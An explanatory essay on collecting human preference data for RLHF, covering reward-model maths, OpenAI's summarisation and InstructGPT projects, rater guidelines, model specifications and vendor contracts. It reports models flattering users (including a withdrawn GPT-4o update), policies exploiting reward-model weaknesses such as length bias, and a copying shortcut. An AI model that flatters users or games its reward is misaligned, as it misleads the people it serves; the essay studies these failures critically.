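# Why getting the feedback data right is often the hardest part of RLHF

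## How human ratings train a language model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Paid raters read two or more answers to the same request and mark the best one. A second model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then learns to write answers that the second model scores highly. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind showed in 2017 that the method could train simulated robots and programs that play Atari games. OpenAI applied it to text in 2019, and in 2022 used it to make InstructGPT, a version of its GPT-3 model that follows written instructions.

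In the later stages of this process, the raters' choices are the main guide to what counts as a good answer. If those choices differ from what the developer wanted, better training only brings the model closer to the wrong target. OpenAI had this problem with its first summarising models.

### From pretrained model to policy

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes the sequence that has since become standard. It begins with a pretrained model, here GPT-3, trained on a very large body of internet text to predict the next token (a word or part of one). Such a model writes fluently but often fails to do what a user asks.

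Supervised fine-tuning comes next. A team of about 40 contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, the requests a user types, and the model trained to imitate those answers.

The contractors then acted as raters. For each of about 33,000 prompts, a rater ranked four to nine answers, most of them from the fine-tuned model. Each ranking breaks down into preference pairs, which consist of two answers to the same prompt and a label marking the one the rater preferred. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs.

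The developers used these pairs to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. They built it from the fine-tuned language model by replacing the final layer, which picks the next token, with one that outputs that number.

The last stage is reinforcement learning. The language model, now called the policy, answers prompts from a set of about 31,000 that have no human labels. Without human involvement, the reward model scores each answer, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely.

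The raters who produced the training data preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and they preferred even a 1.3-billion-parameter version to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. A separate group of raters, who had produced none of the training data, favoured InstructGPT at about the same rate. But Ouyang and colleagues cautioned that the procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their raters and researchers.

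### The mathematics of a preference

To turn choices into scores, developers usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. For two answers A and B to the same prompt,

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here r is the score, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%. If A scores 1 point higher, its predicted win rate is 1 / (1 + e^(−1)) ≈ 73%, and if it scores 3 points higher, the rate is about 95%. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings is used to estimate the chance that one beats the other.

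Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each pair the loss is

loss = −log σ(r(preferred answer) − r(rejected answer)),

averaged over the dataset. A reward model that puts the preferred answer 1 point ahead incurs a loss of 0.31 on that pair; one that puts it 1 point behind incurs 1.31. Suppose that 73 of 100 raters pick A over B. The average loss is then lowest when A's score is about 1 point higher. The gap therefore reflects how often raters chose A, and nothing about why. If they chose it because it was longer, the reward model has every incentive to score length.

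Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that only the differences between scores are meaningful. Adding 10 to every score changes no prediction, so developers have to fix the zero point by convention. A preferred answer may also be bad, if the alternative was worse. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the chance of a rater choosing the worse answer shrinks towards zero as the gap in scores grows, but real people sometimes press the wrong button however obvious the choice. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that raters respond at random 10% of the time.

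The policy then trains to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where x is a prompt, y is the policy's answer, π is the policy and π₀ is the starting model, usually the one that came out of supervised fine-tuning. The first term is the expected reward. The second is a penalty for moving away from the starting model: KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) over the answers the policy writes. With β at 0.05, making an answer 100 times more likely than it was at the start costs 0.05 × ln 100, or about 0.23 points of score. Without some such charge, Liu and colleagues explain, the policy may drift far from its starting point and exploit weaknesses in the reward model. Ouyang and colleagues also mixed ordinary pretraining text into this stage, because the policy otherwise got worse at some standard language tasks.

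*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a simpler method that trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, using a similar loss but no separate reward model or reinforcement learning. The method still depends on the same labels.

### Why developers learn a reward instead of writing one

In a game such as Go, the reward for reinforcement learning is simply winning. Christiano and colleagues began from tasks where nobody can write down an accurate reward, such as a robot cleaning a table or scrambling an egg. A programmer could write a rough formula based on the robot's sensors, but the robot would often satisfy the formula without doing the job. Demonstrations help only where a person can perform the task, and having a person score every attempt would take far too long, since these systems need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Instead, people judge a small number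 of attempts, and those judgements train a model that can score any number of others. With 900 comparisons, collected in under an hour, the researchers taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips.

The quality of text is also hard to capture in a formula. ROUGE, an existing formula for scoring summaries, measures how much their wording overlaps with a human-written summary. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) compared ROUGE with raters' choices between pairs of summaries. ROUGE agreed with the raters about 57% of the time when the summaries came from ordinary supervised models. When they came from the paper's better, feedback-trained model, agreement fell to about 50%, no better than chance.

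Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, tried scores out of ten before comparisons. Good raters used the scale differently, many scores bunched around values such as 7 and 8, and scores drifted as the policy changed and raters adjusted to the new answers. Comparisons avoid most of these problems because raters need no fixed scale. Picking the better of two answers is also easier than writing a good one, an intuition that Lambert treats as central to the method in *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF.

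Training on human ratings assumes that people can recognise a good result. A clip of one or two seconds is enough to judge a backflip. Judging a summary properly is harder, because the rater has to read and remember the original, then weigh an omission in one version against a small error in another.

### What goes into a preference dataset

A dataset of comparisons is the product of several decisions, of which the rater's is only the last. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, write the probability of one record, with prompt p, answers A and B, and label y, as

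Pr(p) · Pr(A, B | p) · Pr(y | A, B, p).

Feedback data has a prompt distribution, an answer distribution and a label distribution. For InstructGPT, the prompts came mainly from customers trying out OpenAI's models on a test page. Nearly half asked for a piece of writing, and over 96% of the dataset was in English. The answers came mostly from the fine-tuned model. The labels came from contractors who had passed a screening test and followed OpenAI's written instructions.

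The factorisation is useful because an error in one factor can be impossible to repair in another. Hiring better raters improves only the label distribution. Movva and colleagues give the example of answers that reflect secular or traditional values. If both answers in every pair are secular, or both are traditional, even careful raters cannot reveal a preference between the two. They call a preference measurable when the paired answers differ on the relevant feature, and expressed when the feature predicts which answer raters chose.

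### Intended, recorded and learned preferences

The intended preference is the ranking of answers that the developer would endorse on reflection. The recorded preference is the ranking in the dataset's labels. What the model learns is distinct from both, and can be seen only in its behaviour after training. The three are unusually easy to tell apart in OpenAI's work on summaries, because the researchers published what went wrong.

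Ziegler and colleagues trained GPT-2 to summarise Reddit posts and news articles. Raters picked the best of four summaries at a time, and the main models used 60,000 of these judgements. Raters had written instructions to favour summaries that were useful, accurate and able to stand on their own, and to mark down anything that was not in the source. The instructions did not mention copying. The trained model copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. For 96% of the posts and 84% of the articles, raters preferred its summaries to ones written by people. The only summaries they liked better were cruder still, consisting of the first three sentences of the source.

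This preference was partly reasonable. The researchers checked 30 summaries from each dataset and judged 26 and 29 of the copying model's to be accurate, compared with 8 and 19 for a model trained on human-written summaries, which paraphrased badly. But the raters also preferred the copying model's summaries to the human-written ones, and OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences* (2019) reports that the researchers disagreed, finding the human-written summaries accurate and better at conveying the overall message. They suspected that the raters were taking a shortcut, since looking for copied sentences is very quick.

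That is a guess about how the raters worked, but the agreement figures lend it some support. On Reddit summaries, two researchers picked the same best answer out of four 61% of the time, two raters did so 46% of the time, and a researcher and a rater did so only 38% of the time (guessing would give 25%). If the raters had been applying the researchers' standard carelessly, one would expect them to agree with the researchers at least as often as with each other. They did so on a simpler task, choosing the most cheerful continuation of a story, where raters agreed with researchers 44% of the time and with each other 38% of the time. On summaries they agreed more with each other, as one would expect if they shared a rule of their own. This is weak evidence, because the researcher–rater figures have a margin of error of 5 points either way, but it illustrates an important distinction between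 label noise, which is random, and systematic label error, which repeatedly favours the same feature.

In this case the learned preference closely followed the recorded one, and the problem arose before any training began. In an overnight run from the same project, the labels were fine, but a coding mistake flipped the sign of the reward. The instructions told raters to reject sexually explicit text, so with the reward flipped, the policy learned to write nothing else.

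Stiennon and colleagues took up summarising again the following year. They repeated the earlier verdict, that raters had judged summaries by a different standard from the one the researchers had in mind, and changed how they collected data. The 2019 project had gathered labels continuously while the policy trained, which left so little time for checks that bad work often came to light only after a run had ended. Now they sent out large batches and retrained between them. They also worked closely with the raters:

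- The researchers compared many summaries themselves before drafting the instructions.
- New raters went through paid training, in which they sometimes learned at once which summary the researchers had chosen and why.
- Raters wrote down what they took each summary to mean before they saw the original post, which exposed ambiguities that are easy to miss afterwards.
- Raters could put questions to the researchers in a shared chat room and on video calls.

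OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* reports that the project paid its roughly 80 contractors by the hour, so they earned no more for judging summaries faster.

On a sample of pairs, raters now agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. These figures are hard to compare directly with the older ones, because two people guessing between two answers agree half the time. Rescaled so that guessing counts as 0 and perfect agreement as 100, agreement among researchers barely moved, from 48 to 46, while agreement between researchers and raters rose from 17 to 54. The arithmetic is rough because the projects compared different summaries, but a rise that large is hard to explain by the difference in format.

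It is less certain how much of the model's improvement came from the better data, because Stiennon and colleagues also used larger models and began reinforcement learning from a model already trained on human-written summaries. That starting point alone greatly reduces copying. When Ziegler and colleagues began from such a model and kept the same labelling process, copying of whole sentences fell to 6% on Reddit posts and 30% on news.

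Some gaps remained after the repairs. Raters tended to prefer longer summaries, and the policy drifted to the maximum length allowed. Even without a bug, the reward model learned a stronger preference for length than the raters had. When an edit improved a summary and also shortened it, human judges preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, while the largest reward model tested on such edits preferred it only 62.6% of the time.

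Researchers could measure all this because they used their own judgement of a good summary as the standard. OpenAI warned at the time that the method does not determine what behaviour is desirable, and that researchers' labels are probably the wrong standard for questions people disagree about. Even ordinary requests raise a smaller version of this problem. The InstructGPT raters had not written most of the prompts, so they had to infer what each customer wanted from the text alone.

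### Human feedback in 2026

Human comparisons are now one of several sources of reward. When a task has a right answer, developers can use a verifiable reward, a score from an automatic check such as a unit test or a match against a known solution. Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, says preferences are for the remaining tasks, such as judging which poem is better or which explanation is clearer. For these tasks, developers can instead use rubrics, lists of explicit criteria that a person or a model uses to score an answer. *JudgmentBench* (2026) describes preferences and rubrics as the two dominant forms of supervision where no automatic check exists.

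AI feedback, in which a model supplies the labels or scores, has replaced part of the raters' work, partly because human data is expensive. Lambert puts a small contract for human preference data at around $500,000, with deliveries over about six weeks, and says much of the early data is likely to be thrown away. Many teams new to RLHF skip human data altogether. Some human effort has moved to writing prompts and to tasks at the limit of what models can do.

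Nobody outside the leading companies knows what mix of human and AI labels went into their latest models. No one has released an open model together with all of its human preference data and an account of how they collected it. Outsiders can read a company's published description of how its model should behave and can test the model, but they cannot inspect the labels used to train it.

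## Writing the instructions and getting raters to follow them

OpenAI's 2019 instructions for judging summaries didn't address copying, and the raters and researchers turned out to disagree about it. Rater guidelines, the written instructions on what to reward, are a developer's main chance to state the intended preference before labeling begins. A gap in them can affect tens of thousands of labels before the developer notices.

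### Why "reward good answers" is not enough

People who write rating guidelines try to define a good answer in prose after giving up on a formula. Prose is more forgiving than code because raters can fill gaps with common sense, but the label then depends on the rater's common sense.

Instructions for raters are hard to write partly because the qualities people want in an answer compete with each other. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), an essay about its public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI argues that even a capable model needs more than a goal like "be helpful and safe". The company says intelligence can often replace detailed rules in mathematics, where success is objective, but elsewhere what counts as helpful and safe depends on context and values, and intelligence alone cannot settle which value should give way. Even clever raters given only that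 phrase must each invent their own policy on which requests a model should refuse.

Each exception to a rule also creates new edge cases, and some prompts will fall into them. Suppose a developer adds a rule against insulting the user. Some users ask the model to roast them, and OpenAI thinks it should generally oblige, so the developer adds an exception for users who ask. The developer then has to decide how raters should handle a request for a roast from someone who has just described a bout of depression.

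Much of the standard is unstated and hard to put into words. People can recognize a condescending answer without being able to define condescension, and developers cannot write instructions against faults they have not thought of. Lambert observes that many biases in preference data come from ordinary human reactions and lie outside the criteria a developer would think to give raters. One of his examples is sycophancy, agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of truth or usefulness.

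Developers' standards also change as they read answers. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar and Zamfirescu-Pereira, 2024) presents a tool that helps people write criteria for a model's output and turn them into automatic checks. The study found a problem it calls criteria drift, in which people need criteria to grade outputs, but grading outputs helps them work out their criteria. Some criteria seemed to depend on the particular outputs people saw, so nobody could have written them down beforehand. A developer might begin by asking for thorough answers, read fifty, and realise they wanted complete answers without padding. The first fifty labels would then follow the old standard.

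The people using that tool were setting their own criteria, which paid raters have no authority to do. When raters' standards drift, they either ask the developer for a ruling or depart from the guidelines without the developer knowing. Criteria drift is a good reason for developers to compare many outputs themselves before drafting any instructions, as Stiennon and colleagues did with summaries. But this teaches them only about the faults that the current model shows.

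### A worked example: praise for a weak business plan

Suppose a user has designed a monthly box of craft supplies. Subscribers would pay $25, but each box costs $22 to fill and $9 to post. Forty people have joined a waiting list. The user pastes in the plan, mentions that they will put their savings into it next week, and asks the model what is great about it.

Answer A reads: "What a lovely idea, and your enthusiasm comes through on every page. Forty people on a waiting list before launch is a real achievement, and the seasonal themes give them a reason to stay. You should be proud of this."

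Answer B is: "Forty people on a waiting list before launch is a real achievement, and the seasonal themes give them a reason to stay. I'd look at the cost of each box before you put your savings in. Each one costs $31 to fill and post, so you lose $6 when you sell it for $25, and more subscribers would mean bigger losses. Charging $35 would leave you a small margin."

If a guide's criteria are warmth and accuracy, it doesn't settle which answer a rater should prefer. Answer A is warmer. If "accurate" means containing no false statements, the two are equally accurate, since everything factual in A is true. If it means leaving the user with a true picture, B is much more accurate, but the guide has no rule for weighing accuracy against warmth. Adding helpfulness as a criterion doesn't settle the choice either, because A does what the user asked and B does what the user would probably be grateful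 for a month later.

Two conscientious raters can therefore follow the guide and give opposite labels. If 60 out of 100 choose A, the reward model fits those labels best by scoring A higher by ln(60/40), or about 0.4 points, and training then pushes the policy slightly towards flattery. The outcome may also depend on who judges. Lambert passes on a question, inspired by OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, about whether the person who wrote a prompt should also judge the answers, given the risk of sycophancy. The person who wrote the craft-box plan might well prefer A.

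This rule would rank the answers: "If an answer leaves out a flaw that would probably change what the user does next, rank it below any answer that points out the flaw. Use warmth to choose between answers that deal with the flaw equally well." It puts the qualities already on the list in order. If 90 out of 100 raters now choose B, the best-fitting gap is ln(90/10), or about 2.2 points in B's favour.

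The rule also applies to answers the developer may not have had in mind. A third answer that explains the $6 loss and calls the user an idiot would lose to B on warmth but beat A. Some developers would accept that ranking, while others would add a clause to change it. They would also need to decide how the rule applies when the user has already fixed the costs and wants a cheerful paragraph for a launch party, or when the "flaw" is only the rater's hunch that nobody buys craft boxes. However the rule is worded, raters who don't do the subtraction will miss the loss.

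### What OpenAI has told its raters

In 2022, OpenAI published its instructions for InstructGPT's raters, which remain a popular public example. Raters judged whether answers were helpful, truthful and harmless. "Helpful" meant following the user's intention, which included answering the question the user meant to ask, writing clearly and not rambling. An answer was untruthful if it was false or misleading.

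Ouyang and colleagues first told raters to put helpfulness to the user above the other two qualities when labelling the training data. For the final evaluations, they told raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, explaining that these were what they really cared about. They had not trained the model to put these first because that would have meant deciding when it should refuse its user, which they left for later work.

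As an exception, the evaluation guide let raters prefer an answer that was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, unless it was about a high-stakes matter such as therapy, a loan application, or medical or legal advice. In borderline cases, raters asked themselves which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant who was trying to help them.

With the craft-box plan, the two sets of priorities could easily produce opposite labels. A rater who puts helpfulness first and takes the request at face value picks A, while one who puts truthfulness and harmlessness first picks B, because A misleads by omission and could cost the user their savings. The researchers trained the reward model only on labels that put helpfulness first. They knew that the recorded preference differed from the intended one even when raters made no mistakes.

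The model's behaviour was consistent with its labels. Ouyang and colleagues listed among its main limitations that it usually followed instructions even when doing so could cause harm. When they told it to be as biased as possible, it produced more toxic text than GPT-3 models of the same size. The labelling order did little to discourage this behaviour, though it may not be the whole cause, since any training in following instructions encourages it too.

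Four years later, leaked documents gave outsiders a look at a more recent guide. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reported for the news site 404 Media that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to review real ChatGPT conversations. For each task, the reviewer reads the user's prompt, sometimes with a summary of what that user has asked about before. They then write down what they believe the user wants, and rate and critique a set of answers.

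In the middle stage, reviewers write down what they think the customer meant. InstructGPT's raters also had to guess this, because they had not written the prompts. The guess may be wrong, but writing it down lets a supervisor tell a reviewer who misread the request from one who understood it and has different taste. For the craft-box plan, if one reviewer wrote "wants encouragement" and another wrote "wants to know whether to invest", that would explain opposite ratings.

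According to Cox, one of the guides defines an excellent response as one that understands the user's intent, helps accurately, and is clear, natural and "appropriately warm" in style. The documents also show the more specific aims of making ChatGPT less sycophantic and stopping it from presenting itself as human. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026), which draws on the same reporting, gives examples of the wording rules. ChatGPT may say that it found some information, but not "I know what that's like", and it may not begin a sentence with "as a chef". Reviewers also check for condescension, emojis and "AI-speak".

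The ban on human-sounding phrases is much easier to apply than the goal of avoiding sycophancy. A reviewer can spot a forbidden phrase in seconds, though a model could drop the phrase and still imply that it has a personal history. To spot sycophancy, the reviewer has to know what an honest answer would have contained, and "appropriately warm" doesn't specify how much warmth is too much.

Reviewers pay less attention to accuracy than the definition of an excellent response would suggest. Tech Times UK reports that they flag only obvious mistakes, and infers that other teams check the facts. Splitting the work this way is sensible, because a good judge of tone may know nothing about tax law. But someone at OpenAI, rather than the rater, then has to decide how much a factual error should count against a pleasant style. It is also unclear how directly the ratings affect the model, because Cox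 describes contractors training ChatGPT, while Tech Times UK describes an evaluation process.

One reviewer said that the rules constantly change and often conflict. This is a single worker's account, but it fits what is known about earlier projects. Ouyang and colleagues also revised their instructions during their project, partly because some were confusing or inconsistent.

### The case for short, open instructions

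Anthropic's early work took nearly the opposite approach. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai and colleagues asked crowdworkers to choose the more helpful answer, or in separate sessions the more harmful one, and mostly let them decide what those words meant. They wanted to test training methods rather than define helpfulness. They also hoped that a large, varied dataset reflecting many people's intuitions would be as worthwhile as a smaller one that they had checked and filtered more intensively.

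Collecting separate data for the two qualities meant that raters didn't have to trade one off against the other. The researchers made that trade-off themselves when they chose how much of each dataset to train on. Raters also marked how strongly they preferred an answer on an eight-step scale. Lambert notes that training used only which of the two answers they preferred, so a slight preference counted as much as a strong one.

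Short instructions have advantages besides their low cost. If a developer wants to know which answers people like, a long guide is a problem because it replaces the raters' reactions with the tastes of the staff who wrote it. Ordinary readers are good judges of whether an explanation was clear to them. Long guides also introduce contradictions, as the Project Lily reviewer complained, and individual rules go out of date. OpenAI once advised its models to show their working before answering questions that needed a calculation. It now says that models learn to do this through reinforcement learning without the advice.

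But a developer who leaves "helpful" undefined cannot easily tell whether a rater made a mistake or read the word differently. If half the raters choose the flattering answer about the craft boxes, the developer has no written standard to correct them by, and retraining them would amount to writing the guide after all. Anthropic could accept this drawback more easily than a company with a product to ship, because it was studying the method.

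A good compromise would be to let raters use their own judgment where the developer wants to measure their reactions, and to give them precise rules for conflicts the developer already knows about. These rules can be short. The one that settles the craft-box case is two sentences long, and it helps raters rank the two answers more than a page listing the virtues of a good response would.

### Public statements of intended behaviour

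Rater guidelines are usually private, but some companies publish the standard they are aiming for. OpenAI released the first version of its Model Spec in 2024, and Anthropic publishes a constitution for its Claude models. OpenAI says it writes the Spec chiefly for people, including its own staff, and calls it "an interface, not an implementation". The Spec describes the behaviour OpenAI wants but leaves out most of how the company trains for it, so it isn't a labelling guide. It is still the closest thing outsiders have to a written record of OpenAI's intended preference.

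The Spec deals with conflicts mainly by ranking instructions. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the version from October of that year, acknowledges that the company's own goals can conflict and directs the model to a "chain of command". Each instruction has a level of authority, and where two clash the model should follow the higher one:

- Hard rules, such as those against helping to build a bomb, hold whatever a user or developer says.
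- Defaults such as truthfulness and objectivity give way only to an explicit instruction.
- Defaults about tone and style can give way to a hint from the context.

This is more useful than a list of virtues, but it still requires judgement. When the craft-box user asks what is great about the plan, that is certainly a hint about tone, but two readers could disagree about whether it is also an explicit instruction to leave out the losses.

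The Spec includes short examples for grey areas, usually with one answer that complies and one that does not. In one example, a user wants help with a business plan for a tobacco company. The compliant answer helps with the plan, and the other begins by raising ethical questions. Each example is in effect a preference pair with the reason for the label attached. OpenAI says it includes only a small number of examples and often chooses hard prompts near a boundary, where an example is most informative.

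On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values so that they can use good judgement in situations their instructions do not cover. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company also dropped most of the rules on style. OpenAI also says the model should not tell people what it thinks they want to hear.

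The new text comes close to settling the craft-box case. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes two passages from it. One warns against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval", and the other against a model that privately decides what a person really wants. OpenAI wants the model to consider how the user might respond to overlooked consequences, raise them where appropriate, and leave the decision to the user. That favours answer B, which mentions the loss without telling the user to abandon the plan.

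Mowshowitz is less impressed by the new examples. He thinks many of them have answers that several considerations already support, so a model or a reader can't learn from them what to do in a difficult case. He also points out that the five values, which few people would object to, often conflict. Both criticisms would apply equally to training material for raters, who learn very little about the guide if they practise only on easy pairs.

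He contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's constitution, which puts more emphasis on character and virtue. In the version it published in January 2026, Anthropic explained its reasoning at length, said it generally preferred cultivating good judgement to setting strict rules, and kept absolute prohibitions to a short list. The choice affects anyone who scores answers against the document. Scorers applying a rule know which feature to look for, while an appeal to good character may cover more situations but leaves them to decide what a person of good character would have written.

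*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) tested documents of this kind for gaps. The researchers generated more than 300,000 scenarios that each forced a choice between two values a specification might support. They gave them to twelve leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and scored how strongly each response favoured one value or the other. The models diverged significantly in more than 70,000 scenarios.

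The idea behind the method is that disagreement between models points to places where the written guidance is weak. If a document clearly determines the right response, models trained to follow it should respond alike. Where the models disagreed most, the researchers found 5 to 13 times as many violations of the specification as in scenarios with little disagreement. They traced the trouble to three kinds of fault:

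- Some principles contradicted each other.
- Some passages were too coarse to separate a better response from a worse one.
- Some wording supported more than one reading, and models behaved inconsistently as a result.

All three have counterparts in the craft-box example. "Warm" and "accurate" conflict, "accurate" doesn't help raters choose between two answers that contain no false statements, and "helpful" has two meanings.

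The ratio does not measure how often models break their specifications in everyday use, because the researchers built the scenarios to make values conflict. Disagreement between companies' models may also reflect different training, and the study found consistent differences in what each family of models prioritized. Still, the method is a cheap way to find sentences that need rewriting, and a developer could try something similar on a rater guide before paying anyone to apply it.

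Stating the intended behaviour clearly does not guarantee that a model will follow it. The Spec already discouraged sycophancy in April 2025, when OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that flattered users so much that the company withdrew it within days. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists agreement with the Spec as one of several things OpenAI considers when choosing rewards, alongside correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The company concluded that it also needed strong tests to back up its stated goals.

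OpenAI gives several reasons why its models still fall short of the Spec. Training may lag behind the latest version of the text, or may accidentally teach something that contradicts it. No training process covers every situation, and a model can give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently elsewhere. Buyers of preference data also face the first problem, because revising the instructions doesn't change the labels that raters have already produced under the old version.

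### Six weeks with a data vendor

Many developers hire a data vendor, a company that recruits and supervises raters for several clients, instead of managing raters themselves. The guidelines then become part of a commercial contract. Lambert describes the usual cycle from the developer's side.

Once the contract is in place, buyer and vendor agree on detailed instructions that set out priorities and corner cases. This is an awkward time to finalise them, because the buyer has not yet seen many labelled answers and criteria drift has barely begun. Vendors also plan their workforces weeks or months ahead, and buyers have to book raters for mathematics and coding well in advance. A buyer may therefore be unable to stop for a fortnight to rewrite the instructions.

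The labels then arrive in weekly batches over the roughly six weeks of the contract. In the first weeks, the buyer and vendor calibrate by narrowing down the goals and the method. If the buyer reads a batch and finds that raters are rewarding something unintended, it can ask the vendor to correct them.

Keeping early batches labeled under a flawed guide can be worse than throwing them away, even though they were expensive. Suppose that under the first version of a guide 70% of raters chose the flattering answer about the craft boxes, and under the corrected version 90% choose the candid one. A reward model trained only on the new labels would score the candid answer about 2.2 points higher. If it were trained on equal numbers of old and new labels, the candid answer would win only 60% of the time and score only 0.4 points higher, so most of the benefit of the better rule would be lost.

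The buyer also needs to find out whether the labels improve the model, which takes longer than reading them. Lambert says the aim is for the data to be visibly helping by the fourth or fifth week, which leaves a week or two of a six-week contract to act on the result. Buyers therefore need their training and testing systems ready before the first delivery, or they will find out what the vendor should change too late for it to matter. Teams doing this for the first time sometimes reach the last weeks without a clear improvement and have to keep collecting comparisons of answers from models they have little confidence in. Even for experienced buyers, Lambert thinks millions of dollars' worth of data probably never makes it into a final model, and he regards this as a normal cost of the business.

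Good labels can also become less useful as the model changes. Developers prefer on-policy data, meaning feedback on answers written by the model they are training or a closely related one, because models differ in their tendencies and mistakes. Lambert concedes that the need for such data is not well documented. His evidence includes published accounts of early Claude models and of Meta's Llama 2, whose developers collected preference data in 14 stages. Human-written example answers, like those used in supervised fine-tuning, stay useful longer because they do not depend on comparing a particular model's outputs.

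The craft-box plan shows why comparison data goes out of date. After a successful round of training, the model stops writing answers like A. Its new answers all mention the $6 loss, but they differ in how bluntly they put it, how much praise comes first and whether they suggest a workable price. The old labels contain little information about these differences, and the rule that separated A from B can't distinguish between the new answers. The developer needs new pairs and a new rule for raters to apply to them.

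## Which prompts and answers raters are shown

Once both answers in every new pair mention the craft-box plan's $6 loss, raters can choose between a blunt answer and a gentle one, but their choices can't show that leaving out the loss would be worse. Even if every label is correct, a reward model trained only on these pairs would not learn from them to give a lower score to an answer that omits the loss.

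### Why shared features cancel out

The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores. Imagine a simple reward model that adds up weighted features:

r = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …

Here f₁ is 1 if the answer mentions the loss and 0 if it doesn't, f₂ might measure bluntness, and training adjusts the weights w₁ and w₂. The gap between two answers is then

r(A) − r(B) = w₁(f₁(A) − f₁(B)) + w₂(f₂(A) − f₂(B)) + …

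If both answers mention the loss, the first bracket is zero and w₁ drops out. Every value of w₁ then predicts the labels equally well, so training leaves it at its initial value, even with ten thousand more pairs of the same kind. Real reward models are more complicated, but they also train on the difference between the two answers' scores.

Whether a preference is measurable in Movva and colleagues' sense depends on the prompts and answers, not on the labels. A developer can therefore check whether paired answers differ on a feature before paying anyone to compare them.

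Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, prove a stricter result for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no reward model. If an excellent answer never appears in the comparisons, a training step leaves its probability unchanged. The proof treats each answer separately. In a real network, all answers share the same parameters, so training on one also shifts the probability of similar ones, but there are no labels for checking whether those shifts are in the right direction.

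### Two datasets with the same instruction

PRISM and Community Alignment are public datasets built to capture how people's preferences differ. PRISM has about 27,000 comparisons from 1,500 people. Community Alignment, described in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), has about 233,000 comparisons from 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Both projects asked people to start conversations about values.

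PRISM collected answers independently from 21 models, using a high temperature, which makes a model's choice of each token more random. Community Alignment instead had one model write several answers at once, with an instruction to make them "represent diverse values".

The answers from PRISM's 21 models varied mainly in style, tone and refusal. On topics such as abortion and religion, Movva and colleagues found that paired answers tended to differ in whether the model engaged with the question. In Community Alignment, the style was fairly consistent but the content varied, with answers offering luxury or budget recommendations, concrete steps or advice about mindset, and optimism or criticism. A rater who followed the same instruction in both projects would therefore have revealed different things about themselves. Movva and colleagues think the difference probably comes from how each project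 generated its answers, though the projects also recruited in different countries and languages.

An experiment by Zhang and colleagues removes those other differences. They made three versions of the PRISM dataset with the same prompts but different answers. The answers came from one Llama model sampled in the ordinary way, from PRISM's original 21 models, or from the same Llama model asked for diverse values. In every version, GPT-4o chose the answer closer to a target value, such as traditional over secular, and it later judged the trained models by the same standard. Because GPT-4o labeled all three versions, its errors can't explain a difference between them. Models fine-tuned on either of the first two versions beat their starting point only about as often as chance, while those fine-tuned on the diverse answers won about 70–90% of the time.

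The ordinary answers failed because the models resemble each other. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in the same five countries about answers to everyday prompts and found that preferences varied widely within every country. Nearly all of the 21 models, answering in English, leaned towards secular values and self-expression. A set of four ordinary answers included a traditional one 15% of the time on average, compared with 60% when the model was told to give diverse answers. Raising the temperature didn't reliably help, since a model can choose its words more randomly and still express the same values.

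A religious rater who tells the model they are struggling with a loss might want an answer that draws on their faith. If all four answers they are shown are secular, they will pick the kindest, and the label won't show that they would have preferred a religious one.

### Correct labels that fit the wrong rule

Even when the answers differ on the feature a developer cares about, they may also differ on something else. Suppose the developer wants accuracy, and raters label 100 pairs correctly. In 90 of them, the more accurate answer is also the longer one. A rule of always preferring the longer answer would then match 90 of the labels, compared with all 100 for a rule of preferring the more accurate answer.

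A reward model can measure length almost perfectly, but it can often only estimate accuracy. Suppose it correctly picks the more accurate answer 80% of the time, and its errors are unrelated to length. The best-fitting reward model then gives an answer ln(90/10), or about 2.2 points, for being longer and ln(80/20), or about 1.4 points, for looking more accurate. A long answer that looks wrong therefore beats a short one that looks right by about 0.8 points.

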